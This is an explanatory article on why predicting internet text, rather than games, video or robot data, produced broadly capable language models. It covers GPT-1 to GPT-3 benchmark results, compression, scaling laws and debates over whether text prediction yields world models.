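# Internet text as the training data behind general AI capability

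## Training on text, and the question of why it worked first

A large language model is a neural network trained first and longest to predict text that people wrote. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. From about 2019, these models began to translate, summarise, answer questions and do arithmetic without separate training for each task, a range of abilities that no earlier kind of AI system had shown. Most of the training text came from the internet, where people had posted it for their own reasons.

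Researchers had sources other than text. Games and simulators offered practice at taking actions, video recorded the visible world, and robots could gather experience by moving through it. In the mid-2010s, many researchers expected general ability to come from games and simulators. It came from text instead, for reasons that have to do with how training works and what each source offers.

### How a network learns from text

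A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Its many adjustable settings, called weights or parameters, determine how strongly each unit affects the next. A network being trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs starts with random weights, so its first answers are random too. After a wrong answer, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Nobody programs in the features that the network uses to recognize images. With enough corrections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the early layers of an image network can come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

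A language model does the same with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, so that "unpredictable" might become "un", "predict" and "able". The network takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". This is next-token prediction. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, wrote the quantity that training should raise as a single line:

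$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the true token at position $i$, the tokens $u_{i-k}$ to $u_{i-1}$ are the $k$ tokens before it, and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. Raising the sum means giving more probability to the tokens the writer used. It is often easier to flip the sign and count in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The loss on one token is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave the true token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one in eight, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. Radford and colleagues' model reached a "perplexity" of 18.4 on the books it trained on, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 18.4 equally likely tokens, or about 4.2 bits a token.

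Such a predictor can also write. A program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back into the predictor, and repeats. If the text so far is a question, a likely continuation is an answer, so a machine that only continues text can seem to respond to people.

In the cat-and-dog example, somebody has to label every photograph, but text needs no labels because the next word is already there. The Stanford lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* describe the method as taking a text, removing a word, having the network guess it, and adjusting the network if the guess is wrong. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the data itself. Each position in a text is a training example, so a page of 500 tokens yields about 500 of them.

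Developers do this at scale in a stage called pretraining, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in very large amounts of text. For a leading system, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which continues text but does not dependably do what a user wants.

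Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as good replies to customers' questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming tasks, the score, or reward, can depend on whether the software passes its tests. One complete attempt, including its reward, is called a rollout. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, attributes much of the recent progress in programming to the fact that a test either passes or fails, whereas the quality of an essay is much harder to judge.

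### The bet on games

In the mid-2010s, many hopes for general AI also rested on reinforcement learning, but without a pretrained model to start from. On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released a platform of about a thousand environments, including Flash games and web-browser tasks, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) saw the pixels of a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. The aim, according to the announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), was a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. AI systems at the time were narrow. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go but could do nothing sensible outside the game. OpenAI's researchers attributed this narrowness to training in which agents started from scratch and pressed buttons at random through tens of millions of trials until some action happened to bring a reward.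 They hoped that a wide range of tasks would give agents knowledge they could carry from one task to the next.

In the same week Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the new strategic battleground was "about environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). As evidence he cited Facebook's software for training agents on the game StarCraft, DeepMind's partnership with the maker of StarCraft II, and Microsoft's conversion of Minecraft into a research platform. Clark had helped to launch Universe, so he was not a neutral observer, but his examples show that other companies were making the same bet. Others in the field disagreed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, that year compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels, was the bulk and reinforcement learning was the cherry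 on top.

The episode is puzzling because the laboratory already knew about the text. The Universe announcement called the internet an "immense treasure trove of information" and proposed that agents use it by looking at web pages and clicking. A little over two years later, the same laboratory was treating web pages as strings of words to predict. Some of the same people worked on both approaches. Alec Radford worked on Universe's environments before he was first author on GPT-1, and Tom Brown, later first author on GPT-3, worked on Universe's recordings of human play.

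Karpathy's project within Universe was an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the years of reinforcement learning on games were "a bit of a misstep". He said an untrained agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from, and that today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on top of a language model. He was speaking in hindsight, though he was there and says he doubted games at the time. His account explains why language models had to come before working computer-using agents, but not why text, rather than some other large body of data, could supply that first stage.

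### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which every position in a text can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Older designs for language had to read a text one token at a time, which wasted much of the power of chips that do many calculations at once. The transformer made it practical to train on far more text, and all the GPT models use it.

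GPT-1 appeared in June 2018, with about 100 million weights. Radford and colleagues pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance. They then trained it again on labelled examples for each task, such as answering school-exam questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. Every task started from the same pretrained model, but each still needed its own labelled dataset and a second round of training.

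GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it attempted translation, summarisation and question answering without any training specific to those tasks, but scored far below specialised systems.

GPT-3 (May 2020) had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from filtered web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on dozens of tasks without adjusting its weights for any of them. They gave it an instruction, or 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continued the text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage by following the whole paragraph, the best earlier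 system got 68% right. GPT-3 got 76% with no examples and 86% when the prompt included a few filled-in blanks, which made it clear that the answer should be a single word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71%, while a system trained for such questions and able to look up documents scored 68%. GPT-3 did clearly worse than that system on Natural Questions, which draws on finer details from Wikipedia, scoring 30% against 44.5%.

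Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million weights, on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose fastest when the prompt contained examples. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by about 10%. An outside review, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. The training objective had not changed since GPT-1, but the network, the amount and variety of text, and the length of training had all grown.

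Test questions circulate on the web, so such results may reflect memorized answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Their analysis found that the remaining overlaps had little effect on most of the tests, and they flagged or dropped the doubtful ones. The Penn Treebank largely avoids the problem because its text predates the modern web and was unlikely to be in the training data. On it, the best perplexity without task-specific training fell from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5, or from about 5.2 bits to 4.4.

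### What counts as broad competence

A system is broadly competent if it can do many unrelated tasks without having been trained for those tasks in particular. AlphaGo was not broadly competent because it could only play Go. GPT-1 could do many tasks, but it needed labelled examples for each one. GPT-3 was the first clear case of a broadly competent system. Broad competence doesn't require excellence, and GPT-3 was often worse than a specialist system.

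The definition allows instructions and examples in the prompt, because a person facing a new task also needs to know what it is, and prompting doesn't change the model's weights. It also allows the task to appear in the training data, as long as nobody had to collect data for that task and train on it. OpenAI attributed GPT-2's results to "naturally occurring demonstrations" of many tasks in web text, and Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task on the spot or recognises a pattern it met in training. Either would meet the definition. An agent that had practised on a thousand games would also meet it if it could then handle an unseen game, a spreadsheet and an email inbox.

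The usual policy term, "general-purpose AI", is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because users can adapt the model to several tasks in biology. That flexibility is useful but much narrower than GPT-3's.

By 2026, language models had advanced far beyond GPT-1. Leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests, from undergraduate examinations in law and chemistry to graduate-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy describes a coding model that works for an hour and coherently restructures an entire code base. The safety report also calls these abilities "jagged", because systems that do well on hard tests fail at some basic tasks and do worse in languages that are rarer in their training data. heise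 online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the findings, lists counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the failures.

Many current systems also take in images and sound, and since January 2025 their gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. GPT-3, from 2020, remains cleaner evidence for the narrower claim that predicting text can by itself produce broad abilities, because Brown and colleagues tested it before any post-training.

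### Four tests for a source of training data

Whether a source can produce broad competence depends on four things:

1. What the objective forces a model to learn. To predict reliably what follows "17 + 25 =", a network needs some way of adding.
2. What the data contains. No quantity of recorded chess games will teach Portuguese grammar.
3. How much of it exists. Wikipedia in English came to about 3 billion tokens, a hundredth of the length of GPT-3's training run.
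4. What each learning signal costs. A signal is any piece of feedback that can correct the weights, such as the true next word or the score at the end of a game, and somebody has to pay for the people, machines or computation that produce it.

A source has to do reasonably well on all four. A random digit generator can produce unlimited data almost for free, but its output contains nothing to learn. A single excellent textbook has plenty to learn from but is far too short to train on alone.

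The alternatives to text as training data fall into four groups. Simulated environments, including games, are software worlds in which an agent can act and receive a score. Video records scenes and events. Robot data records what a machine sensed and did as it moved. The fourth group consists of undigitised books, recorded speech, scientific measurements, and synthetic data, which programs or models generate. All of these are compatible with the transformer, which, as Karpathy remarked to Patel, learns patterns from audio or video as readily as from text. The transformer's arrival in 2017 therefore helps explain when broad capability emerged, but much less why it came from text.

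## What a model must learn in order to predict the next word

Next-token prediction scores a model on a whole text by the average of its losses on the $n$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the true token at position $i$. A model that has learned grammar, facts or reasoning will usually have a lower loss than one that hasn't, even though none of these appear in the formula.

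### What a sum is worth

Suppose a web page contains the text "17 times 24 is", and the model's vocabulary has a single token for every number below 1,000. The correct next token is "408". A model that has learned only that a three-digit number should follow will spread its probability evenly over 900 candidates, so its loss on that token will be $\log_2 900$, or about 9.8 bits. A model that can also estimate will narrow the answer to the 100 numbers from 400 to 499, which lowers the loss to 6.6 bits. If it can also work out the last digit from 7 times 4, ten candidates remain and the loss is 3.3 bits. A model that multiplies correctly and puts 99% on "408" has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Each arithmetic skill lowers the loss, without anyone having to set up arithmetic as a separate task.

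If one token in ten million is the answer to such a multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss over a whole training run by only about a millionth of a bit. Spelling, grammar and common phrases affect almost every token, so learning those lowers a small network's loss far more. This is probably one reason rarer skills tend to appear only in larger models trained on more text.

Memorising the answer to a multiplication would lower the loss as much as working it out. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, so a model could store them all. There are 8.1 billion for five-digit numbers, and hardly any have appeared in print, so a model needs some kind of method. Brown and colleagues found signs of one in GPT-3. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in their test right and 80% of the three-digit ones, though only 17 of the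 2,000 three-digit additions they searched for were in its training data. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that comes from working through a sum rather than recalling it. But the method was poor, as GPT-3 got only 9% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications right, so it would probably have got 17 times 24 wrong.

### Prediction as compression

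The loss also measures how far a model could compress a text, a link people knew about long before neural language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how much information each letter of English carries. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers the figure to 4.03 bits, accounting for pairs of letters lowers it to 3.32, and accounting for whole words lowers it to about 2.1. Nobody had tables for longer stretches of text, so Shannon relied on people's implicit knowledge of the statistics of English.

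Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and the subject got 89 of 129 right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a larger test, on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the subject's first guess was right 60% of the time with the 14 preceding characters known and 80% of the time with 100 known. From the pattern of guesses, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader with 100 letters of context. This range is rough because he had only 100 samples at each context length and his figures vary erratically between lengths.

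Shannon also saw that a predictor can shorten a message. A dash replaces each letter that the subject guessed correctly, and the letters he missed stay. Shannon imagined an "identical twin" who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin could restore the original, because a dash means that his guess is right. The better the two predict, the fewer letters need to be sent.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) uses language models to compress text by arithmetic coding. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and so on to the end of the text. If the true tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide, and specifying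 a number inside it takes about 6 bits, the sum of the three losses (1, 2 and 3 bits). Rounding adds at most a bit or two for the whole message. A receiver with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly. Apart from rounding, the compressed length equals the total loss, so training a language model to lower its loss also trains it to compress text better.

The common program gzip compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, compressed them to 8.3%, or about two thirds of a bit per byte. Chinchilla had Wikipedia in its training data, so it may have memorized some of the text. Radford, Wu and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training set (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019), and GPT-2 still needed only 0.93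 bits per byte on the first tenth of the same file. Gzip mostly exploits repeated strings. Compressing text much further requires other regularities, such as which verb form fits the subject or which country a city is in.

Compressing files with a language model is usually impractical because the receiver needs the model too. At two bytes a weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and Delétang and colleagues calculate that a compressed gigabyte, with the weights included, is 14,008% of its original size. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes, the weights should strictly be counted, and the method saves space overall only on datasets of terabytes or more. Having to predict a huge text with a fixed number of weights favors learning one general rule over many special cases, but the network may not find that rule.

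The breadth of the training text also made a difference. Delétang and colleagues trained a small transformer only on Wikipedia, and it compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of small greyscale patches of photographs. Chinchilla, which had trained on many kinds of text and, as far as anyone knows, no images, compressed the same patches to less than half their size (43.4% in the paper's abstract, 48.0% in its table), compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. The researchers credit in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up the regularities of a new sequence as it reads, with no change to its weights.

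Some researchers had already proposed compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 proposal and the 2006 Hutter Prize, which rewards the best compression of Wikipedia. It also cites later work that found that better compression correlates with better performance on tasks. This is only a correlation, since model size drives both.

### Tasks inside ordinary text

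The next words in a web page are often the answer to a task. GPT-2's training set contained a page quoting a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds better in French, and the next word was "parfum". Another page gave a politician's sentence in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English. A model that can translate will have a lower loss on those words than one that can't. Similarly, the ability to summarize lowers the loss on the last line of an article that ends with its own summary, and the ability to answer questions lowers the loss on replies in a forum.

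Radford and colleagues argued that next-token prediction already includes training on tasks such as translation. Ordinary translation training gives a model an instruction and an English sentence, and scores it on the French. If the same three things appear in sequence in ordinary text, next-token prediction scores the model on the same French words, along with all the other words. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also do such tasks perfectly wherever the text called for them. This argument describes an ideal, and early experiments had shown that models learn tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples. In 2019, nobody knew how close a real network would get to that ideal.

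| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2 | A crude method | The best system then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1 score) | Passage, conversation so far, "A:" | 55 | not given | near the human score of 89 |
| Summarising news (average ROUGE, overlap with a human summary) | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences | 32.8 |
| English to French (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | Pairs of sentences joined by "=" | 5 | slightly higher, replacing word by word | not given |
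| French to English (BLEU) | The same | 11.5 | not given | 33.5 without paired training texts |
| General-knowledge questions (% right) | Sample questions and answers | 4.1 | 1.0 for the commonest answer to each type of question | 30 to 50 with document lookup |

Most of these scores are poor, but how GPT-2 got them is historically interesting. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from the training data, and later found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, about 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had used. GPT-2 had learned some French from that small amount and from English pages that happened to quote it. People on the internet write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a summary, and adding it to the end of an article was enough to make GPT-2 produce something like a summary. Without "TL;DR", the summarization score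 fell by 6.4 points.

Larger models did better on every task. The smallest of the four tested, with 117 million weights, did no better on general knowledge questions than the crude method, while the 1.5-billion-weight version answered 5.3 times as many correctly. GPT-2 was also more accurate when it was more confident, and was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability. Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous marking. The questions came from Natural Questions, the benchmark on which GPT-3 later scored 30%.

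The paper also reported a weakness in how GPT-2 answered "who" questions about a passage. It often just gave a name from the passage, a shortcut that also lowers the loss.

### Scaling laws

If more weights and more text kept lowering the loss, developers wanted to know by how much before they paid for it. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a team largely at OpenAI, trained transformers with anything from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. With enough text, the loss followed

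$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is 0.95. The team counted in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits, but the ratio is the same in either. Similar curves held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

The loss falls slowly as computation grows. At an exponent of 0.050, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. But in the arithmetic example, learning to multiply changed the average loss by only a millionth of a bit, so a drop of a few per cent can reflect many new skills.

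The curves were valuable because they were smooth. The ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss, and when the loss fell on the web text used for training, it fell in step on Wikipedia and on books. A developer could train several small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a run that cost a hundred times more. This made large training runs much less risky, although the line predicts only the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next word, and not whether the model will be able to multiply.

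Developers also needed to know how to divide a budget. Training costs roughly $6ND$ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) for $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, so a model twice as large can read only half as much for the same money. Kaplan and colleagues' curves implied that a tenfold budget should go into 5.5 times as many weights and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods fitted the formula

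$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss due to the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss due to finite training. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because it can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Shannon estimated the corresponding quantity for English letters.

As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same computing budget as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better across a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens for every weight. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and by this standard a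 model of its size should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. This made the supply of text much more important than it had looked in 2020.

Later work has mostly corrected the details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication from the research institute Epoch AI, found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fit of the formula was faulty, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that much of the disagreement with Kaplan disappears after allowing for which weights each team counted and how small Kaplan's models were. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the reported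 model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever sizes are used.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how to count weights but assumed the formula was correct. In that formula, extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In *Skaling* (2026), a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues directly measured the interaction between model size and amount of text. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would predict. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, fitted to the data, before adding $E$, which cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. For the largest runs in Meta's own experiments the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, but for the largest runs in another team's experiments it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. The Meta team also calculates that,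 at the budgets of today's largest models, the best ratio of text to weights differs by up to a factor of 100 between the two formulas. That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 25 billion weights, but it makes the best ratio less certain than the 2025 paper suggests.

Developers now often ignore the ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may train a smaller one on far more text, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local fit to experiments, whose slope can differ between ranges, not a theorem.

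### Shallow rules or an internal model

None of these curves shows whether a model needs understanding to reach a low loss. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it doesn't, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever having seen anything the messages are about, becomes very good at predicting one islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. But when the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and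 conclude that nobody can learn it from words alone.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had heard only two people chatting, whereas web text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. In an appendix, Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", saw it fail, and predicted that any model trained purely on text would fail too. GPT-3, which appeared the same year as their paper, got all of its two-digit additions right. This doesn't refute their definition of meaning, because no test result could show that a text-only model has a link to things outside text. For the same reason, their argument is little help in predicting which tasks such a model will manage.

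Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that language models learn "bags of heuristics", large collections of shallow rules for predicting tokens. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People reject it because they know how big fridges are. A model could instead learn a grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges and forbids the reverse, and with enough text it could learn such a rule for every pair of things. He thinks models trained to predict text will learn whatever is easiest, which will usually be simpler than a model of the world.

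Storing a rough size for each noun takes far fewer entries than storing a rule for each pair of nouns. For 10,000 nouns there are 100 million ordered pairs, most of which never occur in any text. A table of sizes needs only 10,000 entries and also covers the pairs nobody has written about. With a limited number of weights, sizes may well be easier to learn than pairwise rules, and a table of sizes is already a small piece of a model of the world. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has learned one.

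The best-known experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a separate small network, to identify which discs lay on which squares from the transformer's internal activity. It succeeded with few errors. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the activity to represent a board with a disc changed. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had learned an internal representation that worked as a board because this helped it predict the moves.

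Spiegel raises two objections. The first is that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas no description in words determines the whole physical world. The second is that later analysis found Othello-GPT relies partly on rules that don't hold in every game, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 hasn't come up in the list before A4. This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the board, because it can work out the board with many local rules and still use the result as a board. But it does suggest that such a model will fail where its rules don't hold. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a clearer failure in 2024. They trained a transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers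 forced detours.

Some researchers at the large laboratories hold the opposite view. Shane Gu of Google DeepMind headed a slide "Prediction = Understanding" in the Stanford lecture *World of World Modeling* (Gu, 2026). He bases this on Solomonoff induction, a theory of the ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Delétang and colleagues state that, over a whole text, the ideal predictor's total loss is guaranteed to exceed that of any given program by at most the program's length in bits. If a short set of rules produced the data, the ideal predictor will soon do about as well as someone who knows the rules. However, no computer can run the ideal predictor, and no such guarantee covers a transformer trained by gradient descent. In the Othello and taxi experiments, the networks found part of the structure and filled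 in the rest with whatever fit the training data.

Gu proposes training on data from many different situations, which he argues makes it harder for a model to get by on accidental regularities. His example is GPT-3, which trained on text of nearly every kind. He and Spiegel disagree less about the physical world than their slogans suggest. Spiegel says text can't teach skills such as sweeping a floor, washing dishes and driving a car. Gu credits text prediction with an understanding of emotions, but looks to video for an understanding of physics.

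## What people had already put into the text

A digital photograph of a breakfast table is millions of numbers that record how bright each colour is at each point. To get from those numbers to "seven eggs, going cold", a system has to find the edges of things, recognise the eggs, count them, and judge that their temperature matters to somebody. A person who writes "seven eggs, going cold" has already done this work, so a network that learns to predict the sentence starts from the result.

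People wrote most training text after looking at something, sorting it into categories and often reasoning about it. Researchers broadly agree that this helps explain why text worked so well as training data. They disagree about exactly what a network learns from the text, and about whether people learn in a similar way.

### Words as inherited abstractions

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, start with vocabulary. The word "seven" applies to eggs, days and debts, so anyone who knows it can see what seven eggs and seven days have in common. It also lets a person remember an exact quantity and compare it with another the next day. Lupyan and colleagues say that very few people, if any, could invent number words by themselves, but children readily learn them along with the rest of their language. They cite a 2011 study by Spaepen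 and colleagues in which people without number words struggled with exact quantities, although they lived in a society that counted.

Number words also save a network work. To make use of "seven eggs", it only has to learn how "seven" is used with words like "six", "plus" and "a week", and text contains many examples of that. It doesn't need to be able to see or count objects.

Lupyan and colleagues describe a vocabulary as the product of many minds over many generations, rather than a list of the kinds of things that exist in nature. They say it contains thousands of ready-made abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Decimal notation, for example, took several civilisations many centuries to develop, but a child can learn it in a few years. GPT-3 got some sums wrong because it failed to carry a 1. Carrying is a technique that people developed for written decimal numbers,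 and GPT-3 could only have learned it from text.

From these two properties they conclude that a powerful enough learner, forced to predict language, will learn a compressed model of "the world through human eyes". They point to abilities that many researchers had thought a system would need before it could learn a language at all. One is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Another is understanding language systematically, so that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Language models have neither ability before training and acquire both from text.

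Number is probably the best case for this argument, because exact quantities are hard to perceive. Seven eggs look much like eight at a glance, whereas red and green are easy to tell apart. Lupyan and colleagues accept that nobody needs language to learn that water is wet. Their account should therefore hold best for abstract subjects such as mathematics, law and other people's motives, and worst for whatever an animal can learn by looking and touching.

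Other researchers start from the same premise but expect less of the models. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell restates a view he published with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They regard language models as cultural and social technologies, not as intelligent agents on the way to general AI. Their view is mostly about the models' place in society and does little to predict which tasks a model will manage.

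### Copying the mind

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also treats text as the output of minds. He thinks this should make people doubt that language models learn as humans do. *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) proposes that training copies the mind's functions from what people have written. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the result a crude copy. He offers this explanation as an alternative to the inference that the mind probably learns by something similar to next-token prediction, because next-token prediction is simple and produces abilities like the mind's. Physicists accept Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far it stretches, by similar reasoning, because it is simple and predicts well.

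In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things on a wall. In Levine's version, human minds cast the shadow and the internet is the wall. Others use the metaphor to make different points. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* puts GPT in a second, deeper cave, where it can't see even the shadows and only hears the prisoners talking about them. Quanta Magazine describes a hypothesis from a team at MIT that text and images are both shadows of the same real world, so vision models should eventually come to represent it in much the same way as language models. Levine's view gives a reason to expect vision models to have a much harder time doing so, because nobody has interpreted their data beforehand.

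In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine asks Patel to imagine a camera pointing out of the window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A system that tries to predict everything in the picture could spend decades studying ice particles in the clouds without ever getting to how the crowds behave. In text, Levine says, people have already reduced the scene to the parts they care about. He uses this to explain why models that predict video have so far gained less general ability than models that predict text, although the idea of getting intelligence from video prediction is the older of the two. LeCun (2026) says in *Learning Abstractions* that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised by how well such a simple method worked for text.

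The gap between text and video fits Levine's explanation but doesn't prove it. Video also takes far more computation to process, and it is less obvious how best to score a predicted image than a predicted word. Either problem could have held video models back even if cameras recorded exactly what people care about.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts explain why text worked, and both imply that a model will do badly on things nobody has written about. They differ mainly over how people become intelligent. Levine thinks humans came to understand the physical world through experience, using a way of learning that language models have skipped. Lupyan and colleagues think humans also get much of their intelligence by copying. A child who learns to count, for example, is taking over the results of other people's thinking.

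The two views lead to different predictions about a machine that never encounters language. If Levine is right, a machine that learns in a sufficiently human way could in principle work most things out from experience, and text is a shortcut. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, the same machine would lack the abstractions that people took millennia to build, and however well it learned, it would struggle with analogies and with understanding what other people think.

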